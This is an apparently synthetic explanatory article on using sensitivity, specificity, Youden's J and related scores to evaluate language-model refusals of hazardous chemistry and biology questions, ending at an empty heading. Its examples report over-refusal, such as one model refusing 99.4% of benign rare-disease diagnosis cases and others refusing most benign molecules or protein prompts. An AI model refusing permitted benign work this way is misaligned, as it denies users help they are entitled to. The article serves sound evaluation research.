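# Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J in tests of how language models refuse hazardous chemistry questions

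## How a refusal becomes a test result

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a test with a yes-or-no result separates cases that have a condition from cases that lack it. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that test positive, and specificity is the share of cases without it that test negative. The American biostatistician Jacob Yerushalmy introduced the two terms in 1947. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity, minus one.

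The same figures can be used for a large language model answering chemistry questions. Its developer wants it to refuse some questions (how to make a nerve agent) and answer others (why a buffer solution resists a change in pH). A refusal therefore counts as the positive result, and the condition to detect is hazard in the question. A model *flags* a question when it refuses it or, in a labelling task, calls it hazardous. The *hazardous class* is the set of questions that a test's authors say the model should flag, and the *benign class* is the set they say it should answer. Refusing a benign question is *over-refusal*, the equivalent of a false alarm in a clinic.

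The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a pathologist can often check a screening test against a biopsy, but there is no comparable way to check whether a question is hazardous. The people who write the test decide that, usually with the help of an official list, and competent chemists may disagree with them.

### Why a refusal rate alone cannot rank models

Some safety tests report a single number, the share of questions that a model refused. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), for example, covers two sets of harmful chemistry questions and treats a higher refusal rate as safer behaviour. By that measure, only Llama-3.1-8b, a small model from Meta, behaved appropriately, with a rate of 92.7%. The measure is reasonable when every question is harmful, but a program that returned the same apology to every message would score 100% and rank first.

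In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, eight sets of biomedical questions to find out how much medicine it knew. One set, RareBench, lists a patient's symptoms and asks for the most likely rare diseases. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases (99.4%), while GPT-5 and two older Claude models refused none. These diagnostic cases surely all belong in the benign class, which makes every refusal an error and puts specificity below 1%. Sensitivity can't be computed because the set contains no hazardous questions.

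When a test mixes benign and hazardous questions, the overall refusal rate doesn't show how well a model tells them apart. *onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026) asked models how to synthesise 50 benign molecules and 232 controlled or otherwise hazardous ones. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused almost every hazardous target, but it also refused about 95% of the benign ones when the prompt gave the molecule as a SMILES string, a way of writing a chemical structure as text. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered nearly everything in both classes. A ranking by refusal rate puts these two models at opposite ends, with one of them as the best, even though neither treats a nerve agent very differently from a harmless compound.

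A buyer who picks the model that refuses most or least often may also miss the one that best separates benign prompts from risky ones. In biology, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts. Some prompts were benign and others were dual-use, meaning that an answer could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20, from xAI, separated the two kinds of prompt best, with a J of 0.787, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate.

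### Three things that get scored alike

Published flag rates come from set-ups that differ in what the tester asks for and in what produces the result.

The tester sends the question as an ordinary user would and records the reply. The tester doesn't ask the model whether the question is hazardous, so the model's verdict has to be inferred from its behaviour. A *judge*, which can be a person, a keyword rule or a second language model, classifies each reply as a refusal or not. Judges make mistakes. In the biosecurity study *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a keyword list missed 41 of the 94 refusals that human annotators had identified, mostly where a model declined in indirect language. Partial answers, which hedge or end in refusal but still give some of what the user wanted, are even harder to classify.

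Some tests ask the model to label each question hazardous or benign. This removes some of the guesswork from scoring, but the model can still refuse to give a label, and how the tester counts those refusals can change the result a great deal. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a biology test in which language models had to sort 100 protein sequences standing in for toxins from 100 benign ones. Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, labelled only 29 of the toxin stand-ins, against 82 of the benign sequences. On those labels alone, it had a sensitivity of 0.38 and a false positive rate of 0, so J was 0.38. If each refusal counts as a "hazardous" label, the same replies give a sensitivity of 0.82, a false positive rate of 0.18 and a J of 0.64.

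A provider can also use a separate program to screen questions before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. *BioFirewall* describes such a filter, which removes the description accompanying a gene-editing plan and classifies the plan alone. A filter is a classifier, so sensitivity and specificity apply to it without adjustment.

An outside tester often cannot tell a filter's block from the model's own refusal. Every RareBench refusal that Okonkwo and colleagues recorded arrived as a stop code with no text. Of the 305 refusals in their set of specialist medical exam questions, MedXpertQA Text, 266 also had no text. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning, which suggests that the model had begun to answer before something stopped it. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the outright refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which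 they attribute more to the route of access than to the models' weights. Sensitivity measured through a public interface is therefore best read as the sensitivity of the whole service, including any filters.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose a test contains 100 hazardous and 100 benign questions, and a model refuses 85 of the hazardous ones and 7 of the benign ones. These counts are invented, but the rates come from the synthesis test by Wang and colleagues, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its high reasoning setting, refused on average 85% of hazardous targets and 7% of benign ones. They averaged percentages over categories of unequal size and over four ways of writing each molecule, and they left partial answers out of the refusal rates.

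| | Flagged | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous questions** | 85 (true positives) | 15 (false negatives) | 100 |
| **Benign questions** | 7 (false positives) | 93 (true negatives) | 100 |
| **Total** | 92 | 108 | 200 |

Four figures follow from the table:

- Sensitivity = 85 / (85 + 15) = 0.85. Other names for it are recall and true positive rate.
- Specificity = 93 / (93 + 7) = 0.93.
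- False positive rate = 7 / (7 + 93) = 0.07. This is one minus specificity, and in refusal tests it is the rate of over-refusal.
- Youden's J = 0.85 + 0.93 − 1 = 0.78. Subtracting the false positive rate from sensitivity gives the same number: 0.85 − 0.07 = 0.78.

Sensitivity uses only the row of hazardous questions and specificity only the row of benign ones, so a set with only one class of question can yield only one of the two rates. J compares how often the model flags questions in each row. In the example, the model flags hazardous questions 78 percentage points more often than benign ones, and this gap is its *discrimination*.

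A plain refusal rate uses only the bottom row. The model flagged 92 of 200 questions, a *flag rate* of 46%. A second model might flag 46 of the hazardous questions and 46 of the benign ones. Its flag rate would also be 46%, but its sensitivity would be 0.46, its specificity 0.54 and its J zero, because its refusals are unrelated to hazard. Measuring the flag rate more precisely would not distinguish the two models.

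### If answering counts as the positive result

A tester who cares mostly about usefulness may instead treat an answer as the positive result and a benign question as the case that should test positive. This renames every cell in the table without changing the counts.

| Outcome | Count | If refusal is positive | If answering is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous question refused | 85 | True positive | True negative |
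| Hazardous question answered | 15 | False negative | False positive |
| Benign question refused | 7 | False positive | False negative |
| Benign question answered | 93 | True negative | True positive |

Sensitivity is now 0.93 and specificity 0.85. The false positive rate rises from 0.07 to 0.15 and now measures dangerous answers instead of needless refusals. J is still 0.78 because swapping sensitivity and specificity doesn't change their sum.

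The swap is easy to miss when comparing papers. The model in the example has a false positive rate of 7% under one convention and 15% under the other, and a reader who takes these for the same quantity will conclude that one test found about twice as many errors as the other. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by naming the behaviour. Their "benign compliance" is specificity when refusal is the positive result, and their clean-refusal rate on controlled targets is sensitivity. Refusal is the positive result from here on, whatever convention a paper uses.

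### Where the hazard labels come from

Someone has to assign each question to a row before doing this arithmetic. This is easier in chemistry because governments and treaty bodies already keep lists of dangerous substances. *SafeMol* (2026), for example, describes a collection of 774 hazardous molecules drawn from earlier safety studies and regulatory lists. Its sources include the US agencies for explosives (ATF), drugs (DEA) and the environment (EPA), and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Wang and colleagues used the same four authorities, plus the World Anti-Doping Agency and the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants.

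The lists follow different criteria:

- **Chemical weapons.** OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* has three schedules of toxic chemicals and their precursors. Schedule 1 is for those with little or no permitted use, such as chemicals that states have developed as weapons. Schedule 3 takes in chemicals that industry may produce in large commercial quantities.
- **Drugs.** DEA's *Drug Scheduling* sets out five schedules according to accepted medical use and potential for abuse. Heroin is in Schedule I. Fentanyl, oxycodone and Ritalin are in Schedule II, and Valium is in Schedule IV.
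- **Explosives and poisons.** The British government's guidance *Supplying explosives precursors and poisons* separates regulated substances from reportable ones, for which a seller must report suspicious transactions, thefts and disappearances. The reportable substances in *Control of explosives precursors in Northern Ireland* include acetone and sulfur.

These lists exist to guide inspection, licensing and prosecution, and a test author who uses one takes on its gaps. The DEA warns that its lists are not comprehensive, and that prosecutors may treat an unlisted drug as a Schedule I substance if it is similar enough to a listed one and meant for human consumption. If a test counts every question about an unlisted substance as benign, its benign set could include some quite hazardous requests.

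The score also depends on which substances are tested. GPT-5.5's sensitivity of 85% is an average over five categories. It refused between 92% and 97% of the poisons, explosives, scheduled drugs and chemical-warfare agents, but only 42% of the substances banned in sport. Leaving out the sports category would raise the average to about 96% and J from 0.78 to 0.89. Whether help with making a banned steroid belongs in the same class as help with making a nerve agent is a matter of judgement.

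A larger difficulty is that the lists classify substances rather than the questions a refusal test has to classify. Even under the Convention, the substance alone does not determine whether something is a chemical weapon. According to the annex, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Under Article II, as published by the OPCW, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include research, medicine and protection against toxic chemicals.

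Questions about the same chemical can belong in different classes. A request for a way to make fentanyl at home is hazardous, but a toxicology student may ask why the drug stops people breathing, a laboratory technician how to detect it in blood, and a bystander how to help someone who has collapsed after taking it. If a test classes all four questions as hazardous because fentanyl is a scheduled drug, it counts correct first aid advice to the bystander as a false negative and gives a perfect score on these questions to a model that refuses every prompt containing the word "fentanyl".

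Labelling prompts from a list of hazardous substances works better when every prompt asks for the same thing. *ChemSafetyBench* (2024) mixes questions about chemical properties and legal uses with requests for synthesis methods, so the name of the substance is a rather weak guide to how hazardous a prompt is. Wang and colleagues always asked for a synthesis and changed only the target molecule, so most of the difference in hazard between their prompts comes from the molecule. Even then, a listed target can be an ordinary medicine with legitimate manufacturers, such as Valium, and its "hazardous" label reflects the drug's legal status more than the intent of the person asking.

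## What each metric rewards: the mathematics

A tester has to choose a score to summarise the refusal counts. The invented model that refuses 85 of 100 hazardous questions and 7 of 100 benign ones has a Youden's J of 0.78, and other common scores for the same counts range from 0.78 to 0.92. The choice seems to matter little on this evenly split test, but it matters much more when hazardous questions are rare, as they presumably are among real users' chemistry questions.

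### From tornado forecasts to medical tests

J is older than its name. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Service published the results of three months of tornado forecasts. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, gives a combined table of 2,803 forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. A critic pointed out that anyone could have reached 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time. Nearly all of Finley's correct forecasts were for places and times without a tornado. He missed 23 of the 51 tornadoes, and 72 of his 100 tornado warnings were false alarms.

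The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a different score that year in the journal *Science*, under the title *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, retraces the derivation. Peirce imagined that two witnesses share the work of answering. One is infallible, and the other is completely ignorant and can only guess. The score, *i*, is the share of questions that go to the infallible witness. If the ignorant witness says "yes" to a share *j* of the remaining questions, then in the terms of a refusal test:

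- Share of hazardous questions flagged = i + (1 − i) × j
- Share of benign questions flagged = (1 − i) × j

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *i*, so the score is sensitivity minus the false positive rate, which is J. Finley's forecasts score 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.52.

For the model in the example, *i* is 0.78 and *j* is 0.07/0.22, or about 0.32. Its results match those of a system that identifies the right class for 78% of questions and refuses about a third of the rest at random. Language models don't work like this, but the comparison makes J easier to interpret.

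The American statistician W. J. Youden arrived at the same formula 66 years later, in *Index for rating diagnostic tests* (1950). He wanted an objective way to rate imperfect medical tests and to decide whether two of them really differ. Meteorologists still call the index Peirce's skill score or the true skill statistic, and some machine-learning researchers call it informedness.

### What J measures

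J runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when a model refuses every hazardous question and no benign one, and 0 when it refuses the same share of each. A negative value means the model refuses benign questions more often than hazardous ones. This would be strange for a language model, so a tester who gets a negative value should first check for swapped labels.

*Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* (2018) gives another way to write J:

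J = sensitivity × specificity − (1 − sensitivity) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a tester draws one hazardous and one benign question at random. The model in the example handles both correctly with probability 0.85 × 0.93 = 0.7905 and gets both wrong with probability 0.15 × 0.07 = 0.0105. The difference, 0.78, is the model's Youden's J.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.89 here. J is twice balanced accuracy minus one, so the two always put models in the same order. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) treats them as interchangeable for this reason. In practice, they differ in their chance level, which is 0.5 for balanced accuracy and 0 for J. A balanced accuracy of 0.6 may therefore sound better than the equivalent J of 0.2.

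J does not depend on prevalence, the share of hazardous questions in the set. Ten times as many benign questions of the same kind would produce about ten times as many false positives, so the false positive rate would stay at about 7%. Silveira, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, illustrate this with 500,000 simulated tables. But they chose each table's sensitivity and specificity without regard to prevalence, so they assumed this independence and their results aren't evidence for it.

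The independence holds only while the mix of questions within each class stays the same. Suppose 80 of the 100 benign questions come from school textbooks, where the model refuses 1%, and 20 come from toxicology, where it refuses 31%. The overall false positive rate is 7%. If another tester uses equal numbers of textbook and toxicology questions, the rate rises to 16% and J falls from 0.78 to 0.69, although the model has not changed. The mix of hazardous questions affects J too, as the sports drugs in the synthesis test by Wang and colleagues showed. Two values of J are therefore comparable only if the tests contain similar kinds of question.

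J also has sampling error. It is the difference between two independent proportions, so its standard error in the example is √(0.85 × 0.15/100 + 0.07 × 0.93/100), or about 0.044. The usual 95% interval is roughly 0.69 to 0.87. A test with 100 questions in each class could not reliably distinguish this model from one with a J of 0.73.

### Other scores from the same table

In the formulas below, TP, FN, FP and TN are the numbers of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives.

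| Score | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all questions | 178/200 = 0.89 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 85/92 = 0.924 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 170/192 = 0.885 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 7,800/9,968 = 0.78 |
| Geometric mean | √(sensitivity × specificity) | √0.7905 = 0.889 |
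| Youden's J | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.78 |

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model handles correctly. Precision is the share of refused questions that are hazardous. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. The Matthews coefficient, which Brian Matthews described in 1975, is the Pearson correlation between whether a question is hazardous and whether the model refuses it, with each coded as 0 or 1.

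F1 leaves out the true negatives. With 85 true positives, 15 misses and 7 false alarms, it is 0.885 whether the model correctly answered 93 benign questions or 93,000. If answering, rather than refusing, counts as the positive result, F1 in the 93-question case rises to 0.894, while accuracy, the Matthews coefficient and J stay the same.

### Making hazardous questions rare

The next table holds sensitivity at 0.85 and specificity at 0.93 and varies only the prevalence. The 82% column uses the mix of hazardous and benign molecules in the test by Wang and colleagues. The 0.1% column represents a service where one question in 1,000 is hazardous, a figure chosen for illustration.

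| Score | 82% hazardous | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.864 | 0.890 | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.930 |
| Precision | 0.983 | 0.924 | 0.574 | 0.109 | 0.012 |
| F1 | 0.911 | 0.885 | 0.685 | 0.194 | 0.024 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Geometric mean | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Youden's J | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

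Accuracy barely changes, and the change makes the model look better. Powers (2020) explains why in *Evaluation*. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by prevalence, so it nearly equals specificity when almost every question is benign. If one question in 1,000 is hazardous, a model could answer all the hazardous questions and its accuracy would fall by less than 0.001.

Precision, the share of refusals that are justified, can be very low when hazardous questions are rare, even when J is high. If 100 of 100,000 questions are hazardous, a model that refuses 85% of hazardous questions and 7% of benign ones will refuse 85 hazardous questions and 6,993 benign ones. Only 1.2% of its 7,078 refusals are justified. Medical screening has the same problem. Silveira and colleagues describe an HIV test with a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 98.5%, for a J of 0.98. In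 a population where 0.24% of people have the virus, a positive result is right only about 14% of the time.

To raise precision to 50% when one question in 1,000 is hazardous, the model would have to cut its false positive rate from 7% to about 0.085%, or one benign question in 1,175. Needless refusals would fall from almost 7,000 to about 85 per 100,000 questions, but J would rise only from 0.78 to 0.85. Two models with similar J values can therefore differ greatly in how often they refuse ordinary users.

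As precision falls, F1 falls to 0.024. If answering is counted as the positive result instead, F1 at the same prevalence is 0.96. A paper could report either number for the same model and questions. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, warn that accuracy and F1 can look inflated on unbalanced data. In the 82% column, for example, the model's F1 is 0.911, but a model that refused everything would score 0.90.

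Test designers have good reason to include many more hazardous questions than users would ask, because a realistic sample of 1,000 questions might contain only one, far too few to estimate sensitivity. As Silveira and colleagues note, a study can recruit any number of sick and healthy people and still estimate sensitivity and specificity, but predictive values such as precision need a sample with the prevalence of the real population. The precision in a benchmark paper is therefore a poor guide to whether a question refused by a public service was hazardous, unless someone recalculates it for that service's prevalence.

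### What an error costs

A developer choosing between models cares about the harm that their errors do. The expected cost per question is:

Expected cost = prevalence × cost of a miss × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × cost of a false alarm × (1 − specificity)

A miss is an answered hazardous question, and a false alarm is a refused benign one. A model's expected loss is the weighted sum of its miss rate and false-alarm rate, where each weight is the frequency of that class of question multiplied by the loss from one error. If both weights equal *w*, the expected loss is *w* × (2 − sensitivity − specificity), or *w* × (1 − J), so the model with the highest J has the lowest expected loss. If the weights differ, ranking by J will put some pairs of models in the opposite order from ranking by expected loss.

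The weights on sensitivity and specificity are equal when one miss is (1 − prevalence)/prevalence times as harmful as one false alarm. At a prevalence of 50%, this means the two errors are equally harmful. At one in 1,000, it means a miss is as harmful as 999 false alarms. A tester who ranks models by J for a service with that lower prevalence has accepted this ratio, usually without noticing.

Youden wrote that his index, J, "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives" and that it did not depend on the relative sizes of the sick and healthy groups. In *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, Smits (2010) shows that the first claim is true only when half the population is sick. Otherwise the relative weight of the two errors changes with prevalence, though few doctors would judge a missed cancer differently because cancer was more common at their clinic. At a prevalence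 of 25%, one missed patient counts as much as three false alarms, and at 75% one false alarm counts as much as three missed patients.

Powers derives the same condition differently. He multiplies the ratio of negative to positive cases by the corresponding ratio of the weights given to errors, and J is the right score exactly when the product equals one. His defence of J and Smits's criticism use the same algebra, but Powers wants to rate a classifier independently of any particular population, while Smits wants to choose a test for patients.

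The next table compares the model in the example with two other invented models, one more lenient and one stricter. Each receives 100,000 questions, of which 100 are hazardous. The last three columns give a weighted total of each model's errors, in which a false alarm counts as 1.

| Model | Sensitivity | False positive rate | J | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss counts as 100 | Cost if it counts as 999 | Cost if it counts as 10,000 |
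|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 30 | 999 | 3,999 | 30,969 | 300,999 |
| Example | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 15 | 6,993 | 8,493 | 21,978 | 156,993 |
| Strict | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 2 | 24,975 | 25,175 | 26,973 | 44,975 |

The model with the highest J has the lowest expected loss of the three only when a miss is between about 400 and 1,383 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range the lenient model has the lowest loss, and above it the strict model does.

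Nobody can estimate these costs exactly, but a rough estimate is often enough. *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers* (2007) points out that every classification implies some ratio of costs, even if its designers never discuss one. It recommends checking whether the implied ratio is absurd at the expected prevalence.

For questions about chemical weapons, a miss may well be worse than 999 false alarms. A successful attack could kill many people, while most needless refusals waste some of a student's or chemist's time. The weight given to a miss should reflect how much one answer adds to the risk, which may be small if the user could find the same information in a library or still lacks the materials and skill. But even a developer who thinks that one answer in a million would lead to a disaster could reasonably treat a miss as far worse than 999 needless refusals.

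For household chemistry, the ratio is probably wrong in the other direction. A refusal may hurt someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, or what to do after breathing in fumes. The worst realistic result of a miss is also much less harmful than with a nerve agent, and some of the information is already on the product label. Refusing to answer 999 frightened or injured people to stop one person from misusing a cleaning product seems hard to justify.

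Prevalence will also differ between the two subjects. If one question in 100,000 about toxic chemicals concerned a weapon, ranking by J would weight one miss the same as 99,999 false alarms. If one household question in 50 were hazardous, it would weight one miss the same as 49 false alarms. The weight depends on how rare the hazard is, not how severe. The weapon gets the higher weight here only because of the invented prevalences, and a common, deadly hazard would get a low one. It seems better to score the two subjects separately, each with its own weight for a miss relative to a false alarm, than to combine them into one hazardous class and one J.

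The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after the flag. Smits accepts J for screening in a population where the disease is rare, because a positive result there means only a visit to the doctor. Similar reasoning applies to a chemistry service that responds to a flag with a second check or a limited answer. Each false alarm does more harm if the service refuses outright and users can't appeal.

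### The geometric mean has no fixed chance level

The geometric mean is the square root of sensitivity times specificity. It is useful because a very low value for either rate pulls the whole score down. A model with a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.60 has a J of 0.59 and a geometric mean of 0.77. A model with both rates at 0.78 has a lower J, at 0.56, but a higher geometric mean, at 0.78. The geometric mean thus favours models whose two rates are close together, which a tester might want.

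A more serious problem is that the geometric mean has no fixed chance level. A program that ignores the question and refuses at random with probability *q* has a sensitivity of *q*, a specificity of 1 − *q* and a J of 0, whatever the value of *q*. Its geometric mean is √(*q* × (1 − *q*)), which is 0.5 for a coin flip, 0.3 for a program that refuses 10% of questions and about 0.1 for one that refuses 1%.

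Some models that can tell hazardous questions from benign ones have a geometric mean no higher than a coin flip's. A model that refuses a quarter of hazardous questions and no benign ones has a geometric mean of 0.5, although all its refusals are correct and its J is 0.25. A model whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.4 is worse than chance, with a J of −0.2, but its geometric mean of 0.4 is higher than the 0.3 of a program that refuses 10% of questions at random.

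The square of the geometric mean is sensitivity × specificity, the probability of getting both questions right in a random pair of one hazardous and one harmless question. J is this probability minus the probability of getting both wrong. For a coin flip each probability is 0.25, so J is 0, but the geometric mean is 0.5. A geometric mean of 0.5 therefore means little unless the report also gives sensitivity and specificity.

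### Youden's J or the Matthews coefficient

J and the Matthews coefficient both correct for chance. On an evenly split test they usually give similar values, but they can differ widely when one class is rare. Chicco and colleagues give the relation between them:

Matthews coefficient = J × √[prevalence × (1 − prevalence) / (flag rate × (1 − flag rate))]

The two scores always have the same sign, and they are equal when the flag rate matches the prevalence. When one question in 1,000 is hazardous, the model in the example flags 7.1% of all questions. The square root is then about 0.12, and multiplying by it reduces 0.78 to 0.10.

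Powers argues for J, which he calls informedness. He regards prevalence as a property of the population, outside the experimenter's control, and wants a measure of the classifier that doesn't change with it. He explains J through betting at fair odds, where someone who guesses breaks even in the long run and someone who always knows the answer wins every time. J is the probability that a bet is made from knowledge rather than by guessing, much as Peirce's *i* was the share of questions that went to the infallible witness. Powers warns that a system can have a lower J than another and still score higher on precision, F1 or accuracy.

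The argument for the Matthews coefficient is that someone who has to act on a refusal wants to know whether it was justified, which can't be worked out from sensitivity and specificity without the prevalence. Chicco and colleagues point out that the Matthews coefficient is high only when sensitivity, specificity, precision and the share of answered questions that are benign are all high. Among about eight million possible tables, they found some where the Matthews coefficient was only 0.2 while J reached 0.9. A model with those scores separates hazardous from benign questions well, but most of its refusals are of benign questions. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, went further and proposed the Matthews coefficient as the standard measure for all two-class problems.

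The disagreement dates back almost to the index's introduction. In 1885 Myrick Doolittle responded to Finley's forecasts with a score that, as Beh shows, is the square of what is now the Matthews coefficient. For one of Finley's four data sets, with 14 tornadoes in 934 forecasts, Peirce's index (J) is 0.77 and Doolittle's score is 0.34, or 0.58 after taking the square root to put it on the same scale. J is high because Finley predicted 11 of the 14 tornadoes, while Doolittle's score is lower because 14 of Finley's 25 warnings were false alarms.

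The scores can also rank the models differently. On an evenly split test, the lenient model from the cost table has a Matthews coefficient of 0.72 and the model in the example has 0.78, the same order as J gives. At a prevalence of 10% the lenient model leads by 0.77 to 0.66, and at one in 1,000 by 0.21 to 0.10, because it produces so few false alarms. In the cost table, however, the lenient model was best only if a miss counted as less harmful than about 400 false alarms. A developer worried about chemical weapons would probably give misses more weight than that. The Matthews coefficient therefore also weights misses against false alarms implicitly, and its weighting is harder to see than J's because its factor includes each model's flag rate.

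Chicco and colleagues concede that prevalence in a test set is often arbitrary, because it depends on how many healthy controls the researchers happened to recruit. In that case, they suggest, it may be best to ignore measures that depend on prevalence. This counts heavily against their own measure, the Matthews coefficient, in refusal tests, where prevalence is nearly always arbitrary. The 82% prevalence in the test by Wang and colleagues reflects how many molecules they chose for each class, and a hundred extra benign targets would have changed every model's Matthews coefficient.

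J is therefore better than the Matthews coefficient for comparing models on a constructed test. The Matthews coefficient is useful when the questions are a fair sample of real use, or when a tester has recalculated it for a realistic prevalence. Its fall from 0.78 to 0.66 at a prevalence of 10% is already larger than many gaps between competing models, although *How to evaluate performance of prediction methods?* (2012) states that class imbalance affects it only in extreme cases. Dangerous chemistry questions are likely to make up much less than 10% of real use.

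Neither score can replace sensitivity and specificity. Chicco and colleagues note that prevalence, sensitivity and specificity are three separate quantities, and that combining them into one number loses information. If a paper gives sensitivity, specificity and the number of questions in each class, a reader can calculate every score in this section for any prevalence and any relative weighting of the two kinds of error. The reader cannot work backwards from a single score, because a Matthews coefficient of 0.66 could come from the model in the example at a prevalence of 10% or 82%, or from a quite different model on an evenly split test.

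## Models that refuse almost everything or almost nothing

A model that refuses every chemistry question has a Youden's J of zero, and so does a model that answers every one. Some real models come close to these extremes. In the protein-design test by Weidener and colleagues, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of prompts and had a J of 0.038, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite refused 1.1% and had a J of 0.030. Both are *near-constant classifiers*, which give almost every question the same result whatever its class. A reader could not tell from J alone how differently the two models behave.

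### Why J is zero when refusals ignore hazard

A program that refuses at random with probability *q* is equally likely to refuse hazardous and harmless questions, so its expected J is *q* − *q* = 0. If it refuses everything (*q* = 1) or nothing (*q* = 0), its J is exactly zero on any test that contains both classes. At *q* = 0.5, its J is zero only on average, and with 100 questions in each class it would fall between about −0.14 and 0.14 in 95% of tests.

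A model also has a J of zero if it follows a rule unrelated to hazard, such as refusing every question longer than 50 words when long questions are equally common in both classes. A J of zero means that the model refused the same share of each class, so a refusal gives no information about which class a question came from. The model may still distinguish hazardous from benign questions within a topic. It could refuse 90% of hazardous and 10% of benign questions about explosives, do the reverse for drugs, and have a J of zero overall. Calculating J for each topic would reveal this.

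A poor judge can also push J towards zero. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, work out how a judge's errors distort a measured rate. If a judge recognises a share *a* of real refusals and mistakes a share *b* of answers for refusals, then:

Measured refusal rate = a × true rate + b × (1 − true rate)

If the judge makes the same errors on hazardous and benign questions, the measured J (the hazardous refusal rate minus the benign one) equals (a − b) × true J. Here a is the share of refusals that the judge labels as refusals, and b is the share of answers that it labels as refusals, so a − b is the judge's own J. A keyword list that detects 53 of 94 refusals, like the one in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, would reduce a true J of 0.78 to a measured J of 0.44, even if it never labelled an answer as a refusal. A judge that labelled every reply as a refusal would give any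 model a measured J of zero.

### Small negative values

Collot and colleagues describe a negative J as systematic misclassification, which a tester could correct by reversing every result. For example, reversing all of a filter's decisions to block or allow would change its J from −0.5 to 0.5. A value just below zero is usually due to sampling error and doesn't justify reversing the results.

DeepSeek R1 had the only negative J in the protein-design test, at −0.004. Weidener and colleagues classify any J below zero as systematic inversion, but DeepSeek R1 refused only once in 235 replies to benign prompts and never in 235 replies to dual-use prompts. A model that refused once, at random, would have a negative J half the time.

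A broader count of refusals makes the inversion look more serious. The paper's supplement gives R1 a benign refusal rate of 11.9%, apparently because it includes replies that the judges called non-responsive, meaning empty, cut off or off-topic. Of R1's replies to dual-use prompts, 4.7% were non-responsive. On this count J is about −0.07, too far below zero to be chance if the replies are independent. However, nearly all of R1's refusals were on scripting tasks, which supply only 5 of the 47 benign prompts. In a follow-up experiment, one judge mislabelled many long, substantive replies from R1 and other models as non-responsive. A negative J is better evidence of real inversion if its interval stays below zero when the tester counts prompts instead of replies, and if it appears on several kinds of task.

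### How the flag rate limits J

A model that flags nearly every question has few chances to treat benign questions differently. Let *f* be the flag rate and *p* the prevalence in the test. The flags come from the two classes in proportion to their size:

f = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate

Since J is sensitivity minus the false positive rate, replacing sensitivity with the false positive rate plus J gives:

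J = (f − false positive rate) / p

The false positive rate cannot be below 0, so J cannot exceed f/p. Replacing the false positive rate with sensitivity minus J gives:

J = (sensitivity − f) / (1 − p)

Sensitivity cannot be above 1, so J cannot exceed (1 − f)/(1 − p) either. Both limits apply at once:

J ≤ min[f/p, (1 − f)/(1 − p)]

On an evenly split test, a model that flags either 95% or 5% of questions cannot have a J above 0.05/0.5, or 0.10. A J of 1 is possible only when the flag rate equals the prevalence.

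Comparing J with this ceiling shows whether the few prompts a model treats differently from the rest belong to the right class. In the protein-design test, Claude Opus 4.7 refused every dual-use prompt and far too many benign ones (76.6%). Its flag rate over these two classes was 88.3%, which puts the ceiling at 0.234. Its J was also 0.234, because every reply that was not a refusal went to a benign prompt. Kimi K2.6 had a ceiling of 0.132 but a J of only 0.038, because 11 of its 31 replies that were not refusals went to dual-use prompts.

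A provider can also use the ceiling when it has no hazard labels for its users' questions. If it believes that about one question in 1,000 is hazardous and its service flags one in 10,000, J cannot be higher than 0.1. If the service instead flagged 30% of the same questions, J could not be much above 0.7.

The same equations recover both rates from J:

- Sensitivity = f + (1 − p) × J
- False positive rate = f − p × J

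If a paper reports J with the flag rate and the prevalence, readers can calculate sensitivity and specificity. If it reports J alone, they can't tell a model that refuses everything from one that answers everything, because J is 0 for both.

### Scores that make a constant model look good

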